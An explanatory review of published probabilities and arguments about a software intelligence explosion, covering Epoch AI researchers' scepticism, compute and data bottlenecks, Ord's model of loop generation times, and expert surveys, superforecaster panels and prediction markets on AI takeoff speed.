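In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave "something like a 15% chance" that software would improve more than 100,000-fold in a year once AI had automated AI research. Several other current and former Epoch AI staff also doubt that a software intelligence explosion is likely, but they did not give numerical probabilities. Most of them accept that the loop could begin but doubt that it could run for long on a fixed stock of chips.

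### What each of them said

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, makes the longest case against a software explosion. In April 2025, Erdil and Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu discussed the subject with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. That September, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, gave a 15-year forecast in *AI in 2040* that rests on similar doubts. In November, Ho and Whitfill wrote about the weak evidence on both sides, three months before Ho gave his estimate.

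| Who | When | Wording | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | 2025 | "about as likely as not" | A software-only singularity, if researchers' effort were the only input to research |
| Erdil and Barnett | 2025 | "an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one" | A software-only singularity, with compute and data also needed |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | "Quite high" | A software-only singularity, if human-level AI arrives in 2027 |
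| Sevilla and Edelman | September 2025 | AI 2027's ending "looks basically correct" | What follows automated research, if progress turns out not to need much compute for experiments |
| Ho and Whitfill | November 2025 | "quite plausible" | A software intelligence explosion, taking estimates of r at face value |
| Ho | February 2026 | about 15% | More than five orders of magnitude of software progress in under a year, after automation |

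Besiroglu's answer is consistent with his scepticism. He reasoned that if human-level AI came as early as 2027, companies would not yet have much more compute, so most of the gain would have to come from software. The AI Futures Project's model also links early arrival with fast takeoff.

Ho's 15 percent is lower than most of the other published numbers largely because his threshold is higher. Davidson gave 10 to 40 percent for almost the same event, a range that includes Ho's number. Ho's event is slightly easier to reach because his wording, unlike Davidson's, doesn't require hardware to stay fixed.

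Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of ten. How Ho's estimate compares depends on how much progress a normal year contains. Forethought counts a tenfold gain in effective compute, from hardware and software together, as one year, so Ho's threshold is five years of progress. But Ho thinks software alone now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. If hardware adds another factor of four, a normal year brings a fortyfold gain and Ho's threshold is only about three years of progress. He would then be much more sceptical than Forethought.

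### Gains that came with bigger computers

Epoch's sceptics think much of the past progress in software depended on growing compute. Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that traditional software has improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly as fast as hardware. AI algorithms improved at the same pace until the deep learning era, then sped up when compute growth did. He added that important new methods tend to come from companies with a lot of chips, and that several of them, including the transformer, were ways to use more hardware.

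Patel doubted that one trend had caused the other. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that if research needs both good ideas and compute, a shortage of either can hold it back, so a well-run company can beat a badly run one that has more chips. Erdil's reply explains Patel's example, but it doesn't show how much compute matters.

Ho's February article for Epoch AI draws on a more direct test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, a modern transformer and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. A thirtyfold increase in compute had made the transformer's advantage about four times as large without any new algorithmic ideas.

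Extrapolating to 10^23 calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Earlier estimates attributed such gains to research effort. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would need new ideas to replace them.

The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and Ho is wary of it. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. That observation favours the loop, and Forethought's estimate of r already includes a discount for the problem.

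A team at the University of Chicago came to a similar view by reviewing the literature and running small tests. They reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

The best reply is that there may be ideas that work well without larger computers, and that a huge workforce of very capable AI researchers could find them. Ho suspects such ideas are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. But companies whose compute multiplied every year had less reason to look for them.

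In the future that Sevilla and Edelman think most likely, algorithmic progress is so closely tied to compute that if compute growth fell to a tenth of its present pace, algorithmic progress would too. One of them said that if this is wrong, automating AI scientists would lead to "wild superintelligence basically the day afterward". They called this a very important uncertainty but did not estimate its probability.

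### A loop that fades within one order of magnitude

Erdil and Barnett make the most specific claim about how far the loop could go. They assume that research requires both thinking and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other. They borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, they write, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

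The arithmetic supports the low estimates. Suppose labour and compute count equally at the start and compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, ten times as much labour raises total research input 2.4-fold, a thousand times as much raises it 4.5-fold, and no amount can raise it much more than fivefold. With Forethought's other central values unchanged, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 once software has improved about 2.2-fold. For progress to keep accelerating through a tenfold gain, r would have to start at about 1.8, and for Greenblatt's 500-fold gain it would have to start at nearly 8, more than twice the top of Forethought's range.

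The loop could still start under Erdil and Barnett's limit. In their example, software progress could jump when AI takes over the research, speed up for a doubling or so, and then slow as experiments run short of chips. That would meet the condition for Forethought's 58 percent estimate, which requires only that progress accelerates for a while. It would fall well short of three years of progress in one year, since a tenfold gain is about one year of progress by Forethought's measure. Someone could therefore accept both the 58 percent and Erdil and Barnett's limit.

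The elasticity of 0.7 is the weak point, because it describes factory workers and machines, which may be a poor guide to AI researchers and their experiments. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research, and they admit that the elasticity could be 1 or higher, in which case the limit disappears. They chose a value from another industry because shortages of one input commonly hold back the rest of an economy, and they think we should presume the same of AI research until someone shows otherwise.

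Proponents have two good replies. Patel argued that researchers need experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment takes. If a company can repeat an old training run with a hundredth of the compute, it can run many more of them on the same chips. This helps less if the informative experiments have to use models as large as the newest ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that better research taste makes every experiment more valuable.

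Patel also cited Kokotajlo's poll, in which researchers thought they could get by fairly well with much less compute. Erdil questioned such answers because a researcher who loses most of their chips can still use discoveries by others who kept theirs, whereas nobody has seen the whole industry work with 30 times less compute. Besiroglu said some companies give their training teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he wanted them to publish the results. He thought even those results might not settle the question, because companies rarely let compute and staff get as far out of balance as they would in an explosion.

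### Data from wide deployment

Erdil also argues that AI needs information from outside the data centre. On the podcast he said that today's models learned from text the whole economy had put on the internet over about 30 years, and that training a leading model on only 100 billion words or fragments of words would be very difficult. He expects that teaching AI new skills will take similar stores of data, which companies can collect most cheaply by putting AI to work in many places. ChatGPT already collects such data on a small scale when it shows a user two answers and asks which is better.

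He said that an operation much smaller than the whole world economy might be enough to sustain the feedback without wide deployment, but that companies would have little reason to choose it when deployment brings in both data and revenue. He found the loop much more plausible if hardware and data collection grew along with software.

This argument is strongest for skills that can be tested only in the outside world, such as running a business or managing people. It applies less to AI research, because an AI can often check an idea by training a small model. A company might therefore get much better at building AI while its systems improved more slowly at other work. Forethought also counts better data as better software, so progress from data can still drive the loop. Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI systems could filter existing data, check answers and write more varied problems. Davidson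 later argued that a shortage of data may slow every step without stopping progress from accelerating.

### Tens of billions spent on training environments

A reader commenting on Ho's article at Epoch AI gave a different reason for doubt. AI companies increasingly train models in "environments", simulated tasks such as fixing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, where software can score the result. The reader expected companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work by the time they automate AI research, and possibly more on other training data. By then, people would already have made the easy improvements, leaving the harder ones to the automated researchers. The reader called this one of the main reasons for not expecting a software-only singularity.

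The reader's point follows from the definition of r, which depends on cumulative effort. If companies have spent very little on environments, a small project can double the total, but once they have spent tens of billions of dollars, the next doubling costs tens of billions more. Spending was already large in early 2026. Ho reported that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had annual revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data.

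Yet an automated workforce could repeat that effort quickly. If people had spent $30 billion over three years, nearly all of it on labour, a company with 100 times as much labour could match the total in about 11 days. Ho himself raised the possibility that building better environments could be enough to drive an explosion. Past spending would be a serious obstacle mainly where the work needs human experts, real customers or slow experiments, which extra AI labour can't supply. The reader made the related point that synthetic data comes mostly from fields such as programming, where answers are easy to check.

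Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a rapid improvement in the quality of RL environments is unlikely to push AI progress above its trend, which gives the sceptics some support from an unexpected source. But people still do most of the work of improving these environments, so the argument applies more to the next few years than to a fully automated company.

### Automation across the whole economy

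Erdil and Barnett also question whether AI would automate AI research long before other work. They expect AI to take over ordinary jobs gradually, because a researcher needs many of the same abilities as other workers, such as carrying out long projects, using a computer and coordinating with colleagues. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6. They argue that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will have taken over a large share of other jobs.

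Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. Developments since 2025 also suggest that AI companies can automate much of their own work early. Claude, for instance, now writes most of Anthropic's code. But writing code is only part of research, and Erdil and Barnett's argument is about the last tasks to be automated.

Those remaining tasks can hold back the rest of the research. Erdil and Barnett note that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated large parts of research with only modest effects on its overall speed. Full automation would remove this limit by definition, but the sceptics' objection would still apply to when full automation arrives and what the rest of the economy looks like by then.

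Erdil and Barnett also argue on economic grounds that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. They estimate that research and development produced only about 20 percent of US labour productivity growth since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings produced about half. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and much of the benefit of research goes to other companies. They therefore expect growth from AI to come from a "general automation explosion" in which hardware, robots and data all expand together.

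These figures don't show whether software progress can keep accelerating, because a small share of the economy could still produce a powerful feedback loop. They are more relevant to whether companies would devote scarce chips to trying. A commenter at Interconnects, an AI newsletter, answered a similar doubt by pointing out that successful AI researchers would save far more compute than they used. OpenAI has also publicly set a target of building an automated researcher, which suggests that at least one company considers the investment worthwhile.

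These researchers are sceptical about the software loop, but they don't think AI will stay limited. In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its authors wrote that AI would eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain. The article says economic growth could become ten or more times faster than it is today.

### Disagreement inside Epoch, and departures

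Epoch has no official probability and says that each article in its newsletter represents only its authors' views. Its researchers' timelines for advanced AI have also differed by decades. In the March 2025 podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Erdil thought AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, while Barnett expected the abilities needed for explosive economic growth in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. Six months later, Sevilla and Edelman gave dates of around 2034 and 2035 for AI that can do all cognitive work as cheaply as people.

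Erdil and Barnett also gave explicit probabilities in that conversation, but for other events. Erdil put a 15 percent chance on AI matching the human brain by the end of the decade, or 25 percent if ability depends mainly on compute. Ho's estimate is also 15 percent, but it concerns what happens after AI has automated research. Barnett was 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap human-level AI would raise economic growth above 30 percent a year. That growth could come from robots and factories as well as software.

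Erdil said in the podcast that he had underestimated progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue, and that he had shortened one of his forecasts from 40 years to 30. These surprises are good reasons to expect automated research sooner, but they provide little evidence about how much compute that research would need.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu have left Epoch. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for automating ordinary work, so they now have a commercial interest in the route they had predicted. Ho, who was still writing for Epoch in 2026, is less certain. He came to think an explosion less likely after looking into the evidence, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out, and he sees "quite a lot of room for disagreement".

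## Critics who reject or limit the loop without giving a number

Many critics of the idea of a software intelligence explosion have published arguments against it but no probability. Most of them accept that AI already helps with AI research. They doubt that this feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating, that it could accelerate without limit, or that it would soon transform the world. Because they give no numbers, a list of published estimates overrepresents people who take the idea seriously enough to quantify it.

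### The missing estimates

Published estimates are probably biased upward somewhat, because a careful estimate takes a lot of work and someone who finds the idea far-fetched has little reason to do it. Davidson and Houlden, for example, had to choose ranges for four uncertain parameters. If five researchers thought an explosion had a 50 percent chance and five others thought it had a 5 percent chance, but only the first five published a number, the published average would be 50 percent, while the average for all ten would be 27.5 percent.

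Some objections don't convert easily into a probability. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea of AI quickly making itself far more intelligent than people rests on unsupported growth assumptions. If that is right, the idea's defenders have not made their case, but no particular probability follows. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't think self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff.

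Some people who believe in the loop also give no probability for it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he expects superintelligence by 2030, and Pachocki expressed a "strong expectation" about self-improvement without giving a percentage. Nobody knows how many people on each side have unpublished estimates, so there is no reliable way to correct the published average.

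### A loop several times too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam comes closest to giving a number. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains on tests bring sharply diminishing returns, and that measured progress shows no runaway acceleration. Keeping the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and may take better AI as well. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He also writes that he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been before, so it would be a mistake to treat the lack of a stated probability as zero.

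His chart of the loop's strength refers to a model by nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate the strength by multiplying three quantities:

- r, the returns to research effort
- how much research effort grows, in percent, when AI ability rises by 1 percent
- how much AI ability rises, in percent, when software efficiency improves by 1 percent

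The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on an index from Epoch AI and find that, for that to happen, one extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's figure of 5 to 10 times implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This gap shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9 percent has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

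Naam's evidence from trends has a different weakness, because the choice of axis can decide whether progress appears to accelerate. Suppose four successive models get 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75 percent of tasks right. Progress appears to slow on a chart of accuracy, since each gain is half the last. But the same models average 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks per failure, so progress appears to accelerate on a chart of that measure, or to follow a straight line if the axis is logarithmic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a similar example from chess, where programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

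This problem affects the calculation of loop strength less than it affects a curve fitted to test scores. Stretching the scale for AI ability raises the third quantity and lowers the second by the same proportion, so the product stays the same.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously had in two. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio, a sceptic, objects that such benchmarks cover only work a computer can check.

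Naam's argument should lower forecasts about the next few years more than longer-term ones. An example is the 20 percent chance that METR's experts gave to a threefold speed-up before 2029. The argument should also lower Clark's 60 percent estimate for automated research by the end of 2028, which relies heavily on benchmarks. Smith (2026), who had published Naam's essay on his blog, describes it in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* as an argument that an explosion "is not imminent".

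It has less effect on Forethought's 58 percent, which assumes full automation, while the 9 percent comes from a period when people still did much of the research. Naam applies present data to the fully automated case, but the second quantity could be much larger at that point. His point that ideas get harder to find is already included in r.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is a stronger challenge to the 58 percent estimate. In it, he doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. Lowering Forethought's central value for λ, the benefit of extra parallel labour, from 0.6 to 0.5 would by itself reduce the central estimate of r from 1.2 to 1.

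### Fast growth that never reaches infinity

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studies the most extreme version of the loop, in which AI ability rises to infinity by a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Many models of the loop reduce to one equation:

dA/dt = k · A^n

A is the quality of AI, k is a constant and n is 1 + λ − β in the notation of Chan and colleagues. If n is 1, growth is exponential. If n is even slightly above 1 (equivalently, if r is above 1), A reaches infinity in finite time. The equation therefore cannot describe growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

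Ord shows that this is a result of the chosen formula. If the growth of A is proportional to A · log(A) instead, growth is faster than any exponential, yet A is finite on every date. The time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

where f(A) is the rate of growth. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, a finite time. For f(A) = A · log(A), the integral has no limit. Growth of this kind could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn from one another. Ord admits that only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way, and that duplicated work could easily push the loop out of it.

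The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time". For A to reach infinity by some date, the loop has to complete infinitely many trips before then, so the generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite total.

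In the example below, every trip doubles effective compute and the first trip takes six months.

| Length of each trip, in months | Gain after 12 months | Gain after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6, 3, 1.5, then never less than 1 | 16 times | about 65,000 times |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on (6 divided by the number of the trip) | 8 times | about 1 billion times |
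| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, halving each time | infinite | |

A reaches infinity only in the bottom row, because the trips there add up to 12 months. In the row above, the trips shrink towards zero too slowly for their total length to have a limit. Bigger gains per trip can't make up for this. If every trip took six months, A would stay finite on every date even if each trip multiplied it by a thousand. If the trips shrink fast enough, A reaches infinity even when the gain per trip stays the same.

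Ord thinks it very unlikely that a trip around the loop could become arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Better ways to train a model from scratch take months to develop. Ord therefore considers a path like the one in the second row plausible, in which progress accelerates while the trips get shorter, then settles into a much faster exponential until AI approaches some ceiling.

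None of the published probabilities requires literal infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it, so this argument rules out much less than it might seem to. In the second row, the gain during the second year is about 4,000-fold, which is well above Greenblatt's 500-fold threshold and equal to about 3.6 years of progress at Forethought's rate of roughly tenfold a year.

A minimum trip time would matter for the fastest explosions. If no trip could take less than a month, each one would have to bring the following gain in effective compute:

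| Progress compressed | Forethought's probability | Gain needed on each one-month trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 1.8 times |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 5.6 times |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 6.8 times |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 316 times |

Ord's argument therefore counts most against the 12 percent estimate. Forethought's own test of training time doesn't settle this, because training runs in the test kept getting shorter as progress sped up. The argument counts much less against the 57 percent estimate, or against the 58 percent estimate for r above 1, which requires only a temporary acceleration. Forethought also published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* on its website.

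Progress could still accelerate greatly without a change in the shape of growth. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous. Rising growth rates also would not show that growth would ever reach infinity. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times better after a year but would never reach infinity.

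Ord also gives a reason not to trust precise probabilities much. Small differences near the threshold lead to completely different outcomes, but measurements of AI ability are rough. Data from a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless someone assumes a formula for what comes next. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report how long each trip around the loop now takes them.

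### Automated research in a slow-moving world

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that many people in AI safety combine: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue mainly against the third prediction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces their new research nonprofit, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to speed up such trials rather than treat the delay as a reason to dismiss AI.

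Slow institutions are a reason to lower forecasts of AI's economic effects, such as Barnett's 70 to 80 percent probability of growth above 30 percent a year. But they are little evidence of whether r is above 1, since a software explosion could take place almost entirely inside one company's data centres.

Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. In a test they cite, AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Salvaggio reports that the agents could handle the engineering but did not change their approach when it had clearly failed. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with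 newer models.

Yi and Gosai also found a large gap in *Introducing RSI Bench* (December 2026), which gave 13 leading models 45 AI research tasks and measured how far each got from a working baseline to the best possible score. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, covered 29.7 percent of that distance on average. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on tasks about pre-training, the main stage of training a model. The best possible score can mean perfect accuracy, which people may not be able to reach either, so these percentages don't show how close AI is to replacing researchers.

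Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven abilities could stall the loop, much as in Amdahl's law. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts of training, training can never become more than twice as efficient. They also describe the opposite possibility, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag, so the loop could accelerate without soon producing superintelligence.

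In a separate note, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI does not amount to automating research. He points out that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and have sped up only moderately. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He leaves aside the weaknesses that agents showed in research tests, since better models might soon overcome them.

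These arguments should lower Clark's 60 percent and Amodei's even odds on a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, but they have little effect on estimates that already assume full automation. Narayanan makes one point that would still apply after automation. If everyone uses similar models, their ideas may become more alike. Extra AI researchers would then add less, which would lower r and therefore Forethought's 58 percent.

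Narayanan also wants people to remain a bottleneck because that helps them stay in control. He thinks a fully closed loop would be a better target for regulation than a model's size or ability. If governments or companies followed this advice, an explosion would become less likely, but Davidson and colleagues' 50 percent estimate would stay the same because it leaves out human obstacles.

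## Expert panels, superforecasters, surveys and prediction markets

Surveys can reduce the bias towards people who publish estimates, because they also include researchers who would never have written an essay about it. In the largest survey, 53 percent of the machine learning researchers who answered the question gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance or better of being correct. In a much smaller survey, the median superforecaster gave an 8 percent chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Neither group was estimating the chance of a software explosion on fixed hardware. The question worded most closely to that is on a play-money prediction market with about seven traders.

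### Eighteen forecasters on a threefold speed-up

The 8 percent estimate comes from a pilot study that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published in August 2025. It is the probability that, before 2029, effective compute grows for two years at three or more times its 2018 to 2024 pace.

Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and they expected improvements made after the main training run to accelerate the most. Software therefore probably accounts for most of the probability they gave, although extra hardware counts too.

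METR also asked how the answers would change if AI passed various tests by 2027:

| Condition | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
| AI beats people at day-long tasks on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

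RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. One also thought it left out novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research. The month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' median but hardly moved the experts', which would make sense if the experts already expected AI to succeed at them.

The bottom row is the closest to full automation, the condition behind most of the higher published estimates. The experts' view in that row is in line with Forethought's 57 percent chance of three years of progress in one year. Their event requires the threefold pace to last for two years, which makes it harder to meet than Forethought's, but it also lets hardware contribute, which makes it easier. The superforecasters' doubts suggest that some of them would reject Forethought's figure even if they accepted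 its starting point.

With so few people, the gap between 20 and 8 percent could easily come from who happened to take part. Even if the eight experts were a random sample of their field, a 93 percent confidence interval for the field's median would run from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest. They were not a random sample, and METR says they do not represent AI experts in general. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. On several questions, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

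The two groups may also have imagined different events. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, while the superforecasters were split on this. This may help explain why they disagreed much more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use in one year. For every outcome, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up, but a gap remained.

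### What machine learning researchers think of the argument

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a far larger sample. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, emailed people who had published at leading machine learning venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

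AI Impacts gave some of the respondents an argument in two steps. If AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The 299 people who judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" were spread across the whole scale:

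| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

If everyone is placed at the middle of the band they chose, the average is about 44 percent. According to AI Impacts, 53 percent chose one of the top three bands, compared with 54 percent in 2022 and 51 percent in 2016. ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds, and the median forecast date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers came to expect such AI much sooner but did not become more convinced that an intelligence explosion would follow.

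The 44 percent figure is not the field's probability of a software explosion, because the argument concerns technology as a whole and places no limit on hardware. The argument is also only that the feedback "could" have this effect, so someone might be 90 percent sure that it is correct and still think the outcome unlikely.

AI Impacts asked other respondents two more specific questions. Both assumed that AI could already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

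| Event | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The two-year figures are much lower than 44 percent, partly because their deadline is shorter. Comparing the three questions therefore doesn't reveal how much the wording alone matters.

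Another pair of questions in the same survey shows the effect of wording more clearly. AI Impacts asked some people when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If one change of wording can move an answer by 69 years, a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between two differently worded surveys is weak evidence of real disagreement.

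All of these answers predate reasoning models and coding agents, and the 2023 round appears to be the latest with published results on the explosion question. Katja Grace, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, said in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey on policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't show how likely they think an explosion is, since someone could favour slowing or stopping while putting the probability at only 5 percent.

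### A panel that forecasts the symptoms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It designed the November and December 2025 wave to investigate whether AI-driven research would lead to an explosion of capabilities. The highlights it published in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* give forecasts of things that an explosion might affect, but no probability for the explosion itself.

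| Quantity | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee, $14.2 million in late 2025 | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Three companies with at most five full-time staff, each worth $10 billion or more | 50% chance by the end of 2032, 5% by the end of 2027 |
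| Capacity of very large data centres, 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

These medians fit a future without an explosion before 2030, but they are also compatible with a substantial chance of one. A panellist who thought an explosion 20 percent likely would still give median forecasts that fit a future without one. The upper end of each person's forecast would better show how likely they think an explosion is.

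The forecast in the first row was out of date soon after the survey closed, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, the level the median expert expected at the end of 2030. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecast was still far too slow, but the result is weaker evidence about AI's general progress than a five-year error suggests.

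The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of AGI that the institute collected in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecasts count AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by the end of 2039 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

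Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The chance of a software explosion by then could be higher, because AI could take over research at AI companies while still doing badly in law or management, and the definition of AGI requires competence in all of these fields.

The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

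LEAP's first report also presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. One question asked whether AI progress by the end of 2030 would best match a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each one, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported those shares as probabilities. But someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" and 70 percent to choose "moderate" may think there is almost no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. The institute revised the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The original figures are therefore unreliable as probabilities of rapid progress.

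### The gap between AGI and superintelligence

Since 2021, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have forecast takeoff speed by estimating the time from the first "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, 2021). Metaculus combines their forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight (Metaculus, *FAQ*).

| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile (months) | Median (months) | Upper quartile (months) |
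|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12 | 42 | 142 |
| July 2025 | 320 | 8 | 30 | 120 |
| October 2025 | 332 | | 33 | |

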